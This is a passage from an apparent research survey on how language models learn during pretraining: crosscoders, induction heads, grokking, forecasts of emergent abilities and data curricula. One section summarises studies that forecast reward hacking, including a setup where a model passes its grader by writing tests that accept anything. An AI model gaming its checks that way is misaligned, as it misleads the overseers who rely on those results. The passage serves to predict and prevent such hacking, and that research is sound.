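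Features are hard to track during training. The direction for plural nouns may move as the parameters change, so a dictionary fitted to one checkpoint describes another badly. If each checkpoint gets its own dictionary, the features are numbered arbitrarily, and feature 512 in one dictionary doesn't correspond to feature 512 in the next. Matching features afterwards is error-prone because dictionaries fitted with different random seeds contain partly different features, as *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out.

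A crosscoder avoids the matching step by fitting one dictionary to several checkpoints at once. Researchers run the same text through each checkpoint c and record the activation vector x_c at the same layer and token. Each checkpoint has its own encoder matrix E_c, and the crosscoder adds up their outputs to get a single list of feature strengths f:

f = ReLU( Σ_c E_c x_c + b )

Because of the ReLU, no strength can be negative. Each checkpoint also has its own decoder matrix D_c, which tries to rebuild that checkpoint's activations from the shared list:

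x̂_c = D_c f + b_c

Training minimises

L = Σ_c ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + Σ_c Σ_i f_i ‖d_c,i‖

where d_c,i is column i of D_c, the direction of feature i at checkpoint c. The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises the use of many features. Without the length ‖d_c,i‖ in the second term, the crosscoder could escape the penalty by shrinking every f_i and lengthening the directions to compensate.

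Suppose a feature has strength 2 on some token, and its directions have lengths 0, 1 and 3 at three checkpoints. It adds 2 × (0 + 1 + 3) = 8 to the loss. A length of zero adds nothing, so training pushes the crosscoder to drop a feature from any checkpoint where it does not help the reconstruction. The relative lengths, here 0, ¼ and ¾, indicate when the feature was present. The feature keeps the same index at every checkpoint, even if its direction changes.

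This solves the bookkeeping problem, but partly by construction. If two checkpoints use quite different computations that respond to the same words, the crosscoder can reduce its penalty by treating them as one feature. A shared feature number therefore means that both checkpoints respond to the same thing, though they may compute it differently. *Learning to Read Out* applies a more flexible version to the matrix that turns a model's final activations into token predictions. This version also allows the tokens that activate a feature to change between checkpoints.

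### From word endings to grammar

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders to study how three text-only models learn subject–verb agreement: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM, each with about 1 billion parameters. For each model, they picked four checkpoints around the points where its accuracy or activations changed most. The checkpoints were at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens for Pythia; 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion and 3 trillion for OLMo; and 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion and 341 billion for BLOOM. They then fitted crosscoders with 16,384 features to the middle layer of two or three checkpoints at a time, using 400 million tokens of text.

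The test sentences came from three benchmarks, BLiMP for English and MultiBLiMP and CLAMS for several languages. Each item offers a right and a wrong next word. After "The dogs near the tree", for example, the choice is between "are" and "is". The score for an item is

m = log p(wrong) − log p(right)

and a feature's effect is the amount by which m rises when its strength is set to zero. If the model gives "are" 0.6 and "is" 0.2, m is −1.10. If removing a feature makes the two equally likely, m becomes 0 and the feature's effect is 1.10. To compare checkpoints, Bayazit and colleagues divided the absolute effect at each one by the total across all of them. These are some of the results for Pythia:

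| The feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word ending "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| the noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, the model relied on particular word endings and irregular nouns, and later it relied on whole grammatical categories. Accuracy on the English test rose from about 50% (chance) to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, then stayed flat. The model's features kept changing after that, and many that were important at 286 billion tokens had little effect at 4 billion. OLMo showed a similar shift over a longer period, up to 3 trillion tokens.

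As BLOOM trained, features specific to one language gave way to features shared across languages. At 6 billion tokens the model had a feature specific to English main verbs, while its shared features mostly detected punctuation. Bayazit and colleagues took the ten most important features for agreement in each language and counted how many appeared on more than one list. Among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap dipped slightly at 55 billion tokens and was much higher at 341 billion, although accuracy barely changed between those two points. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of the features Hindi did share responded to punctuation or brackets. Hindi verbs can agree with the object as well as the subject, so some of its features may have no counterpart in English.

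The main weakness of the causal test is that the researchers estimated each feature's effect instead of removing the feature and measuring the change. They used integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients as a feature's strength goes from zero to its actual value. Earlier work found that such estimates correlate strongly with the effects of real removals. The shares also ignore the sign of an effect, so a feature that helped at one checkpoint and did harm at another would appear to play the same role at both. People labelled the features by reading the passages that activated them most, which leaves room for wishful interpretation. The general shift from word pieces to categories is therefore more convincing than any single label.

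### Features that keep moving

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, also applied crosscoders to checkpoints of language models. They found that most features begin to form around one point in training, and that more complex ones appear later. They describe this as a statistical learning phase followed by a feature learning phase, which fits well with the n-gram results.

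A feature keeps changing after it acquires a clear meaning. Barez and colleagues cite work by Xu and others (2025) in which features started as noisy activations, became coherent, and then continued to drift in direction before they settled. This drift can mislead anyone comparing two checkpoints, because a feature that has only rotated can look as if it has disappeared and a new one has replaced it.

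The components that carry out an algorithm may also change during training while the algorithm itself stays the same, a finding the survey attributes to Tigges and others (2024). An attention head that matters halfway through training may therefore contribute little to the same ability by the end. Anyone who attributes an ability to specific components needs to recheck that explanation after further training, even if the model's scores have not changed.

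### Do different models learn in the same order?

Random seeds make little difference to the broad order in which language models learn. Belrose and colleagues compared ten runs each of three small Pythia models and five runs of a 410-million-parameter one, and the n-gram curves looked nearly the same across runs. Van der Wal and others (2025) trained 45 additional Pythia models, nine for each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters, and again found consistent phases. These comparisons, like the five runs of Chang and colleagues, vary the starting weights or the data shuffle. They cannot rule out that a deliberate curriculum would change the order of learning, because a curriculum changes the data much more than another random shuffle does.

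Comparing models from different developers is a harder test, since their data and designs differ too. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran 91 small tasks on checkpoints of ten text-only models from four families. The models had 410 million to 13 billion parameters and up to 1 trillion training tokens. The tasks included copying a string, making a noun plural, naming a country's capital and doing arithmetic in several steps. A task counted as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed 80%.

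The language models learned copying and simple pronoun resolution first, then changes of case, word forms, translation, and finally harder reasoning and combined tasks. The correlation between two models' learning orders averaged 0.81, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. It ranged from 0.64, between OLMo-2 13B and Pythia-410M, to 0.93.

The agreement depends heavily on how one defines "learned". When Liu and colleagues instead recorded when a model reached half of its own best score on each task, average agreement fell to 0.53, and for one pair it was only 0.09. They argue that this relative measure is unfair to weak models, because a model that never exceeds 10% on a task reaches half of that early without being able to do the task. That is a good reason to distrust the lower figure, but the fixed threshold is also biased. Tasks that a model never learns all tie for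 last place, so two models can agree partly because the same tasks are too hard for both. Comparing only tasks that both models eventually master would give a clearer answer.

The researchers also tested whether models learn combined tasks only after learning their parts, for example whether a model can write the plural of "child" in capitals only after it can do each step separately. In 54 of 76 cases, the model learned the combined task no earlier than either part. In 19 it learned the combined task before one part, and in 3 before both. The 54 cases include ties, which are likely with only about 20 checkpoints per model, so the evidence for strict prerequisites is weaker than the evidence for a shared order.

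Tasks that a model represents in similar ways tend to have similar learning curves. For each task, Liu and colleagues averaged the model's activations over prompts it had answered correctly. They estimated the learning curve of a combined task from the curves of tasks with similar averages. These estimates explained 68% to 84% of the variation on average, depending on the model. Because the method needs correct answers to the task, it can reconstruct how an ability developed but cannot forecast one that has yet to appear.

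## Sudden changes during training and attempts to foresee them

Chang and colleagues recorded a million learning curves and found that the loss on many single tokens dropped suddenly, but the overall curve did not show these drops. Early in training, language models also suddenly become able to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the same text, and this change is big enough to show in the overall curve.

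### Following "A B C A B ?" through training

Suppose a model reads A B C A B, where each letter stands for a random token, and has to predict what comes next. The best guess is C, because C followed A B earlier in the sequence. Corpus statistics don't help, since the tokens are random. Early checkpoints predict from token frequencies and don't benefit from the earlier A B, while later checkpoints predict C.

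The mechanism needs two attention heads in different layers. Suppose the prompt contains B followed by C and ends with another B. A previous-token head copies into each position the identity of the token before it, so the position of C is marked "preceded by B". At the final B, an induction head in a later layer attends to the position with that mark and raises the probability of C. This works for any tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training.

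Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 text-only transformers through training. They measured in-context learning with a simple score, averaged over many texts:

score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50

The score is the loss at position 500 minus the loss at position 50, so it is negative for a model that makes good use of context. The subtraction removes much of the effect of general competence. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the gap between the two losses grew from under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural) to about 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training at every model size with more than one layer. With a gap of 0.4, the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. In the same window, induction heads formed and the training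 loss had a small bump.

The changes on real text are also consistent with induction heads. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got much better at finishing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They got worse at the first "Mrs Potter", where an induction head would wrongly predict "Dursley" because it had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Timing alone could still mislead, since both changes might follow from something else, such as the model learning to pass information between layers at all. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture. In attention, each position offers a vector called a key, which other positions compare with what they are looking for. The "smeared key" version mixes each key with the one before it:

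k(j) ← σ(α) k(j) + (1 − σ(α)) k(j−1)

Here α is a trainable number for each head, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. Every position now carries information about the previous token without needing a separate head. One-layer models otherwise never learn much from context, but with this change they did, and deeper models showed their sudden improvement earlier.

This is good evidence that induction heads are enough to produce the jump. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads also removed almost all in-context learning. The researchers had no removal experiments for the largest models and only about 15 checkpoints of each, so that evidence is correlational. A constant score doesn't imply a constant mechanism, because the loss at token 50 keeps falling, so the model has to keep improving at token 500 to maintain the gap. Barez and colleagues cite work by Yin and Steinhardt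 (2025) in which some induction heads turned into a different type of head, which became the main contributor to learning from examples in the prompt.

### Smooth parts and a sudden whole

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied a sudden jump in accuracy in a two-layer, attention-only transformer. A frozen image encoder turned images of handwritten characters into vectors, which the transformer took as input. Each sequence contained two labelled characters, followed by a third from the same class as one of them, which the model had to label. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the model could find the answer only in the context. Accuracy first levelled off at 50%, when the model had learned to limit its answers to the two labels in the sequence, and then jumped to nearly 100%.

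Several induction heads formed, and they were largely redundant. The strongest reached 98% accuracy alone, and the others together reached about 98% without it. Removing any other single head made almost no difference, so a researcher who only removed heads one at a time would have dismissed most of them as useless.

When Singh and colleagues trained the network with only one working head in the second layer, the loss still dropped suddenly, just later. The contributions of multiple heads do add up, but this addition therefore cannot explain why the change is sudden. The result conflicts with Barez and colleagues' reading of the study, which is that many heads develop gradually and add up to a sharp transition.

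Their own explanation is that three smaller computations have to develop together: carrying the previous token forward, matching the query to the right position, and copying the label found there to the output. They tested this by "clamping", or fixing part of the computation in its finished form from the first training step while the rest learns. When they clamped the first two computations, the model learned copying smoothly, with no plateau. When they clamped only the first layer, there was still a sudden drop, but it came after about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000.

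The reason is the same as for the two weights p and q in a linear network, where each weight's gradient contained the other weight. If three numbers should multiply to 1 and each starts at 0.01, their product reaches one half at about t = 99 under gradient flow on the squared error. The time falls to 4.6 if one of the numbers is already 1, and to 0.7 if two are.

Using more character classes made matching, but not copying, harder to learn, while using more labels made only copying harder. Either change delayed the jump. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that in a simplified transformer the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length.

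### In-context learning can fade

Whether in-context learning appears at all also depends on the training data. Barez and colleagues describe synthetic experiments by Chan and others (2022) in which transformers learned from context only if items recurred in bursts within a sequence and the data had a long tail of rare classes. With uniform data, the models stored the associations in their weights instead.

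A model can also lose an ability it gained earlier in training. Singh and others (2023) kept training on such data and saw in-context learning give way to stored associations while the training loss was still falling, so the loss curve did not reveal the change. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) traces this to two strategies that both help and compete with each other. In-context learning is learned faster, but in the long run training favours the strategy that relies more on the weights. When the researchers made the example in the context identical to the one in the query, that long-run bias disappeared and in-context learning persisted. These results come from small models on artificial tasks, and the models that Olsson and colleagues trained on ordinary text showed no such decline. Still, they show that a later checkpoint can lack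 an ability that an earlier one had, even if its loss is lower.

### Transitions that the loss curve hides

Most transitions are too small to show in the overall loss curve. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, trained a 9-million-parameter transformer to add three-digit numbers and looked for the moment it learned to carry. Grouping the output digits by their individual loss curves separated them by position but did not isolate carrying, because a digit that needs a carry also needs ordinary addition, and its loss curve combines the two.

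Their method, POLCA, splits each example's change in loss by direction in parameter space. If a training step moves the parameters by Δθ, the part of the change for example x that belongs to direction b is approximately

⟨b, ∇L(x)⟩ ⟨b, Δθ⟩

plus a correction for curvature. If the step moves 0.1 along b, and the loss on x has a slope of −2 in that direction, then b accounts for a drop of 0.2. The researchers chose the directions in which the loss curved most sharply at successive checkpoints, and then clustered examples with similar histories along each one.

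POLCA's purest cluster for carrying was 97% carries, compared with 51% for clusters based on whole loss curves. In 35.5% of POLCA's clusters, the breakthrough came after step 1,000, when the overall loss had already levelled off. None of the clusters based on whole loss curves had one that late. The 97% somewhat overstates POLCA's advantage, because it is the best result from all clusters, and POLCA gets more chances by clustering each direction separately. But a cluster on one of the top two directions already reached 90%. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, clusters corresponded to grammatical patterns, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The curvature calculations take a lot of computation, and no one has tried the method on a larger model.

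A progress measure starts from the finished mechanism. Researchers work out how the trained model performs a task, define a number for how complete that mechanism is, and compute it at earlier checkpoints. The standard example is grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but generalises only after much more training. It happens, for instance, when small networks learn addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock. Nanda and others (2023), whose analysis Barez and colleagues summarise, found that the finished network used trigonometric identities such as

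cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

which suit the task because angles wrap around too. This circuit grew gradually during the long plateau, while the network still relied on memorised answers. Test accuracy jumped only after the circuit had formed, while training was removing the memorised answers. Varma and others (2023) explain the switch by weight decay, a rule that keeps shrinking the weights and so favours the solution that uses them more efficiently. Grokking experiments repeat a small dataset many times, which pretraining does not, and nobody has shown that their numbers carry over.

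The local learning coefficient requires no knowledge of the mechanism. It comes from singular learning theory and measures how tightly a solution w* constrains the parameters around it. As *Patterning* (2026) sets out, the definition uses only a neighbourhood of w* in which no point has a lower loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings in that neighbourhood whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. As ε shrinks,

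V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where λ is the local learning coefficient and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. For an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum with d parameters, λ = d/2. In the two-layer linear network, with loss ½(s − pq)², every point on the curve pq = s is a perfect solution. The low-loss region is a band around that curve whose width shrinks like √ε, so λ is ½ and not 1, despite the two parameters. A direction in which the loss stays flat adds nothing.

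In Bayesian statistics, λ determines which of several solutions the data favour. With n training examples, the cost of a solution is approximately

n L(w*) + λ log n

and the solution with the lowest cost wins. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies this to the choice between memorising and generalising. When two solutions fit equally well, the one with the smaller λ wins. A solution whose λ is higher by 50 has to lower the average loss by about 0.35 if n is 1,000, but only by about 0.0007 if n is a million. More data therefore make complicated solutions worthwhile, and the switch can be abrupt. Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, so whether real training follows this rule is an empirical matter.

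Researchers estimate λ by random sampling near a checkpoint. The estimates tracked the onset of generalisation in the grokking study, and Hoogland and others (2025) found that estimates for transformers changed at the same points as known developmental events. In both cases the researchers matched the curves to transitions after training had finished.

### Is the jump in the model or in the metric?

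Schaeffer and others (2023) argued that sudden abilities are artefacts of how researchers score them. They were mainly disputing the claim that abilities appear abruptly as models get larger, but the argument applies equally to checkpoints. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts as correct only if all five are right. If the accuracy on each token rises steadily from 50% to 80% to 95%, this scoring rule turns the steady improvement into a jump in the share of correct answers, from 3% to 33% to 77%.

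Pass-or-fail scoring explains some reported jumps, but it can't explain the induction jump, because the in-context learning score is a difference between two losses. Losses on individual examples are also continuous, and they can drop suddenly too. For jumps that appear with scale, *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct answer on two multiple-choice benchmarks and still found a threshold below which models did not improve. Snell, Wallace and colleagues add that the metric people care about is often discontinuous. A program that is nearly right may not run, so a developer who wants to know when a model will write working programs has to forecast that jump whatever its cause.

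### Forked runs

Researchers use forked runs to find what caused a transition, because a curve that bends at the same time is not enough to establish the cause. They restart training several times from the same checkpoint, change one factor (the data order, random seed or data quality), and compare the resulting models.

Frankle and others (2020), whose experiment Barez and colleagues describe, changed only the randomness of the batches. To compare two resulting models with parameters θ_A and θ_B, they measured the loss along the straight line between them:

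L( (1 − α) θ_A + α θ_B ), for α from 0 to 1

Two models are in separate basins if the loss rises partway along the straight line between their weights. When copies of a run continued training with different data orders, those that split early could end up in separate basins, while those that split later tended to share one. Chance differences in data order can therefore decide the broad outcome early in training, but seem to matter much less later. Models in the same basin may still work differently inside, and deliberately changing the data disturbs training more than reshuffling it does.

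Achille and others (2019) found that temporarily degrading the training data early in training left permanent deficits, while the same degradation later did not. This is some of the most direct evidence that the timing of data matters, though the learning rate usually falls during training, so later data also get smaller updates.

In other experiments, researchers changed the mechanism directly. Angelica Chen and others (2024) suppressed the attention patterns that follow grammatical structure in a masked language model, which fills in missing words. This delayed the grammatical ability that normally comes after those patterns. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that copying learned attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint had the opposite effect, bringing out an ability before the model would otherwise have acquired it. The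 rest of the network was apparently ready to support the ability before the model had learned the attention patterns it needed.

### Forecasts tested on known outcomes

Most forecasting studies are retrospective. Researchers check whether data from before a known transition would have predicted it, which makes it easy to unintentionally choose the signal or formula that happens to work.

Snell and colleagues built their forecasts on the observation that fine-tuning a model on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data moves the threshold further. They modelled performance as flat until the pretraining loss L falls below a threshold E, and as a rising line after that:

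performance = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = k (log D)^a + C

They fitted this "emergence law" to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter text model fine-tuned on various amounts of data. They then reduced D to the few examples that fit in a prompt to predict the threshold for a model without fine-tuning. On four benchmarks, the prediction came within 0.1 nats of the threshold seen in existing models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. The method worked up to 4.3 times the training compute in advance for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, 3.9 times for school mathematics, and 2.3 and 1.9 times for the other two benchmarks.

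A tolerance of 0.1 nats is loose, because a small difference in nats can correspond to a large difference in model size. In the same paper, the researchers forecast when a larger LLaMA 2 model would begin to solve hard programming problems, and put the threshold 0.15 nats beyond the 70-billion-parameter version. They estimated that reaching it would take a model of about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion, but no such model existed to test the forecast.

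Forecasts of reward hacking, where a model raises its reward without doing the intended task better, have similar problems. In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) compared responses to the same prompts at successive checkpoints of models about the size of GPT-2. A case counted as hacking if the learned reward rose while the score from an outside AI judge fell. A logistic regression using only measurements from the earlier checkpoint predicted these cases with an AUC of 0.82, meaning that it gave a randomly chosen hacking case a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-hacking case 82% of the time.

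The model is much less impressive as a warning system. Only 6.6% of the test cases were hacking. At the reported threshold, the model caught 79% of them, but five out of six alarms were false. Abahana also split the cases at random, so the same prompts and training runs appear in both the training and test sets, and notes that the result is therefore no evidence of transfer to new runs. The predictors also include the earlier judge score. An unusually high score is likely to fall next time by chance alone, so some of the 0.82 may reflect regression to the mean.

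*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) instead uses an internal probe score to predict reward hacking. Checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time but had a high score reached a rate of 37% twenty steps later, while those that already hacked 15–30% of the time but had a low score reached only 25%. The score therefore helps predict later hacking beyond what the current rate shows.

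### Forecasts made before the outcome

In a prospective forecast, researchers commit to a prediction before anyone has seen the result. Barez and colleagues consider evidence from such forecasts underdeveloped for the transitions that matter to safety, and report none for the local learning coefficient. A few studies from 2026 have begun to provide such evidence.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) predicts when reward hacking will take over during reinforcement learning on programming problems. In one setup, the grader calls a function, run_tests(), that the model can write, so the model can pass by writing tests that accept anything. The simulator stores the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else for each problem, and ignores the network's parameters. It samples answers and updates the probabilities for every problem using rules fitted to earlier runs.

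The simulator used ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter text model to predict the step at which half of all answers would be hacks for eight unseen training recipes on a 4-billion-parameter model. Its median error was 11.3%. Using five real runs of the same recipe to predict five others gave an error of 23.5%, because repeated runs vary so much. The initial rate of hacking predicted the onset poorly. Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose four data orders and trained real models on them. Hacking became dominant 96.6% later on average than with four baseline orders. One baseline deliberately put hack-prone problems early, which may exaggerate the delay, but the simulator's orders were chosen before the real models were trained. The method needs the same pool of problems and a working detector, so it cannot protect against a loophole that nobody has noticed.

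*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) reports predictions of when induction heads form, with all constants fixed before any test model was measured. All six predicted times were within 25% of the actual times, with a median error of 5%. A version using only a single attention score from step 512, 0.36% of the way through training, had a median error of 12.8%. These results appear to contradict *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, which found that the timing depends heavily on a model's random starting weights. Both can be true if the starting weights set the timing and their effect is already measurable a few hundred steps into training. The predictions rely on a previous-token head identified in earlier research, so the method cannot be used to predict an ability whose mechanism is unknown.

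*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes a stricter test. The researchers registered their forecasting rule in advance and applied it once to ten new runs, which used a wider model and less repetitive data than earlier runs. The ability emerged within the predicted interval in all ten. This is encouraging, but ten successes are still compatible with a method that is right only about three-quarters of the time.

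## Ordering pretraining data from easy to hard

Reshuffling the training data barely changes the order in which a language model learns, but a curriculum, which orders the data from easy to hard, is a stronger intervention. Large models are mostly trained on their data only once, so each document affects training at a single moment. Scoring the data for difficulty also takes little compute. Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, calculated each of six difficulty scores for 10 billion tokens in under half an hour on a 72-processor server, while training a small model on those tokens takes about 84 GPU-hours. Their experiments, and the others in this section, used only text, and their models had at most 3 billion parameters.

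### Scores, sorting and pacing

To build a curriculum, researchers give every piece of text a difficulty score, sort by it, and decide how quickly training should move through the sorted data. Many scores are simple formulas. Flesch Reading Ease, an old measure of readability, is

206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

and is higher for easier text. Verb variation is the number of distinct verbs divided by the square root of the number of all verbs. Measures of lexical diversity capture how soon a text starts to repeat its words, and the compression ratio captures how much a standard compression program can shrink it. Other scores look up each word in a table and take the average, using the word's frequency or the age at which people typically learn it.

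These scores often disagree, even on three short sentences:

| Sentence | Words | Distinct words | Reading ease | Verb variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog ran and the dog ran and the dog ran. | 11 | 36% | 111 | 0.58 |
| She opened the door, saw the snow and laughed. | 9 | 89% | 104 | 1.73 |
| Photosynthesis converts atmospheric carbon dioxide into carbohydrates. | 7 | 100% | −66 | 1.00 |

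A curriculum based on readability or distinct words would present the sentences in the table's order. One based on length would reverse that order, and one based on verb variation would put the photosynthesis sentence second.

The simplest pacing rule is to read the sorted data once from start to finish. This is a curriculum only in the looser, modern sense, because the model doesn't see the easy text again after moving on to harder text. Zhang and colleagues also split the data into ten equal groups, from easy to hard, and drew a set number of tokens from each. Linear pacing takes the same number from every group. Quadratic pacing takes about a quarter of all tokens from the hardest group and under 1% from the easiest, and inverse quadratic pacing does the opposite. An interleaved curriculum goes from easy to hard ten times, using a tenth of the token budget each time.

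Linear pacing and interleaving leave the overall mixture of text unchanged, but quadratic pacing changes both the mixture and the order, so a gain over random sampling may not be due to order.

### Two hundred small models

Zhang and colleagues trained more than 200 models, mainly with 500 million parameters and 10 billion tokens of English web text, at a constant learning rate. They compared the models' average accuracy on eight benchmarks with that of a baseline trained on shuffled data. Overall, they report that models trained with a curriculum reached the baseline's performance in 18–45% fewer steps.

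The 45% saving is for reaching 99.5% of the baseline's best score. Matching that score in full saved at most 41.7%, using an interleaved curriculum based on compression ratio. Both figures are the best results from many combinations. Among the interleaved curricula, only those based on compression ratio and length consistently beat the baseline, and the one based on lexical diversity did worse than random order. Sorting by perplexity, a measure of how badly a simple language model predicts the text, helped early and hurt later, probably because much of the least predictable text is noise.

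With strict sorting, five of the six difficulty scores gave the model an early lead, but the lead shrank after about 4 billion tokens. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried the curriculum as a warm-up, followed by another 10 billion tokens of new, shuffled text. With lexical diversity as the difficulty score, the model finished 3.5% above the baseline when it continued from the curriculum's best checkpoint and 2.6% above when it continued from the last one. The 2.6% figure is the fairer estimate because the best checkpoint was chosen for its high performance and came before the end of the sorted data, so that model skipped some of the hardest text.

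The warm-up also helped larger models. It improved results by 2.1% and 3.2% for models with 1 billion parameters trained on two curricula, and by 2.0% for a model with 3 billion. A small model was still ahead by about 3.1% after 100 billion tokens. The researchers repeated six of their main settings three times, without the warm-up, and the advantage held on average. But models this small can barely do some of the tests. One with the same size and token budget averaged about 47% over the eight benchmarks and scored 49% on WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%.

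When a model trained on a sorted corpus peaks before the end, the gain may come from leaving out the remaining text rather than from the order. To separate the effect of selection from that of order, Zhang and colleagues took three curricula whose models peaked early, collected the text each model had been trained on up to its peak, shuffled it and trained a new model on it. The new models beat the baseline trained on the full corpus, so selection accounts for part of the gain. They did worse than the models trained on the same text in sorted order, so order seems to matter too. The comparison somewhat favours the sorted runs, because the researchers cut the data where those runs scored highest.

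### Much longer training

A run of 10 billion tokens is short, even for a small model. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained Pythia models from 14 million to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens. They compared a random order with three others, sorted by increasing word frequency, age of acquisition or verb variation. All four orders used the same 2,048-token samples. Their budget allowed only the random and verb-variation orders for the 1-billion-parameter model.

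The frequency curriculum starts with rare words, even though they might seem harder. Elgaar and Amiri justify this order by noting that trained models had a lower loss on samples with low scores. Many of those samples are source code, which is full of unusual strings but easy to predict. The correlation between score and loss averaged 0.73 for frequency, 0.76 for verb variation and 0.62 for age of acquisition.

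At budgets of up to 60 billion tokens, the four orders looked similar. Later, the smaller models trained in random order got worse, and their loss rose again. Elgaar and Amiri link this to the output matrix, which turns the model's final activation vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In a small model this vector is short, which limits the patterns the matrix can express. They tracked the matrix with a measure called singular entropy,

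H = Σ p_i log( r p_i )

where r is the number of singular values and p_i is the share of their total that belongs to the i-th. Two equal singular values give H = 0, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.37, so a high value means that a few directions dominate. Under random order, H rose sharply late in training in models of up to 160 million parameters. The three curricula avoided this spike. At 410 million parameters, the orders hardly differed.

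Elgaar and Amiri also measured the gradient noise scale, which compares the noise in the gradient with its signal:

B = tr(Σ) / ‖G‖²

G is the gradient averaged over all the data, and tr(Σ) is the total variance of single-example gradients around it. Averaging over a batch of b independent examples divides this variance by b, so B is the batch size at which the variance of the averaged gradient equals the squared length of G. If G has length 2 and the total variance is 400, B is 400/4 = 100.

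In models of 14 to 70 million parameters, B tended to be higher under random order, particularly late in training. In larger models the gap was small and inconsistent. This may be because a curriculum postpones the examples whose gradients vary most, but Elgaar and Amiri did not measure gradient variance at each stage of the sorted data, so this explanation is untested. B also rises when the average gradient shrinks, so a higher B does not necessarily mean more noise.

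As a control, they trained a 31-million-parameter model with the verb-variation order reversed. It lost much of the accuracy advantage that the original order had over random order, so direction mattered for this score. Singular entropy rose earlier and higher than in the original order, but still ended well below its level under random order. Some of the stability may therefore come from grouping similar samples together, whichever group comes first. The control covered only one score and a very small model.

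### The same phases at a different pace

To test whether a curriculum takes a model through different stages of learning, Elgaar and Amiri used a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of a process that moves between states nobody observes directly. Each checkpoint k is in some state s_k, which depends only on the state before it. Each state produces measurements x_k that vary around its own average. The probability of a whole run is

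P(s, x) = P(s₁) P(x₁ | s₁) × Π P(s_k | s_{k−1}) P(x_k | s_k)

where the product runs over every checkpoint after the first.

The measurements were 14 summaries of the weights, such as their average size and their largest singular values. The fitting procedure estimates which state each checkpoint is in, then uses those estimates to update the states' averages and the probabilities of moving between them, and repeats until the values barely change. Adding states always improves the fit, so the researchers compared models using two standard criteria that penalise extra states. Five states scored best on both. Van der Wal and others had also used five states for Pythia models trained with different random seeds.

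Models trained on all four data orders went through the same sequence of phases, but spent different amounts of time in each. Those trained with the frequency curriculum stayed longer in the second phase, while those trained with the other two curricula stayed longer in the third. Elgaar and Amiri conclude that curricula change how long each phase lasts and what data the model sees during it, but do not create new phases.

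This is limited evidence against a radically different course of training. The researchers fitted one set of states and one table of transitions to all the runs together, so the method could not produce separate ones for each data order. They also applied the method only to the 14-million-parameter model. Models with similar weight statistics could still have learned different grammar or facts.

Data order did affect some specific abilities. The researchers tested the finished models on BLiMP, the English grammar benchmark. One of its tests covers objects that move to the front of a clause, as in "I know what she bought", and another covers expressions such as "at least" and "at most".

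| Test | Order | 14M | 70M | 160M | 410M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved objects | verb variation | 54.6% | 77.5% | 76.2% | 82.2% |
| Moved objects | random | 42.4% | 63.9% | 75.0% | 83.7% |
| "At least", "at most" | word frequency | 35.5% | 43.8% | 80.5% | 89.1% |
| "At least", "at most" | random | 61.9% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 85.6% |

The verb-variation curriculum gave the smaller models a large advantage on moved objects, but none at 410 million parameters. The frequency curriculum did badly on the second test at every size except the largest, where it was slightly ahead. Elgaar and Amiri picked these tests because the differences were large. On many other tests, no ordering was consistently best.

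### What else the sorting changes

Sorting text by a linguistic score also sorts it by source. In the frequency curriculum, much of the programming material from GitHub and Stack Exchange came early, abstracts of medical papers were most common near the middle, and general web pages came late. Any benefit could therefore come from training on code before prose rather than on easy text before hard text. Elgaar and Amiri acknowledge this and suggest sorting within each source or keeping the mixture of sources constant throughout training.

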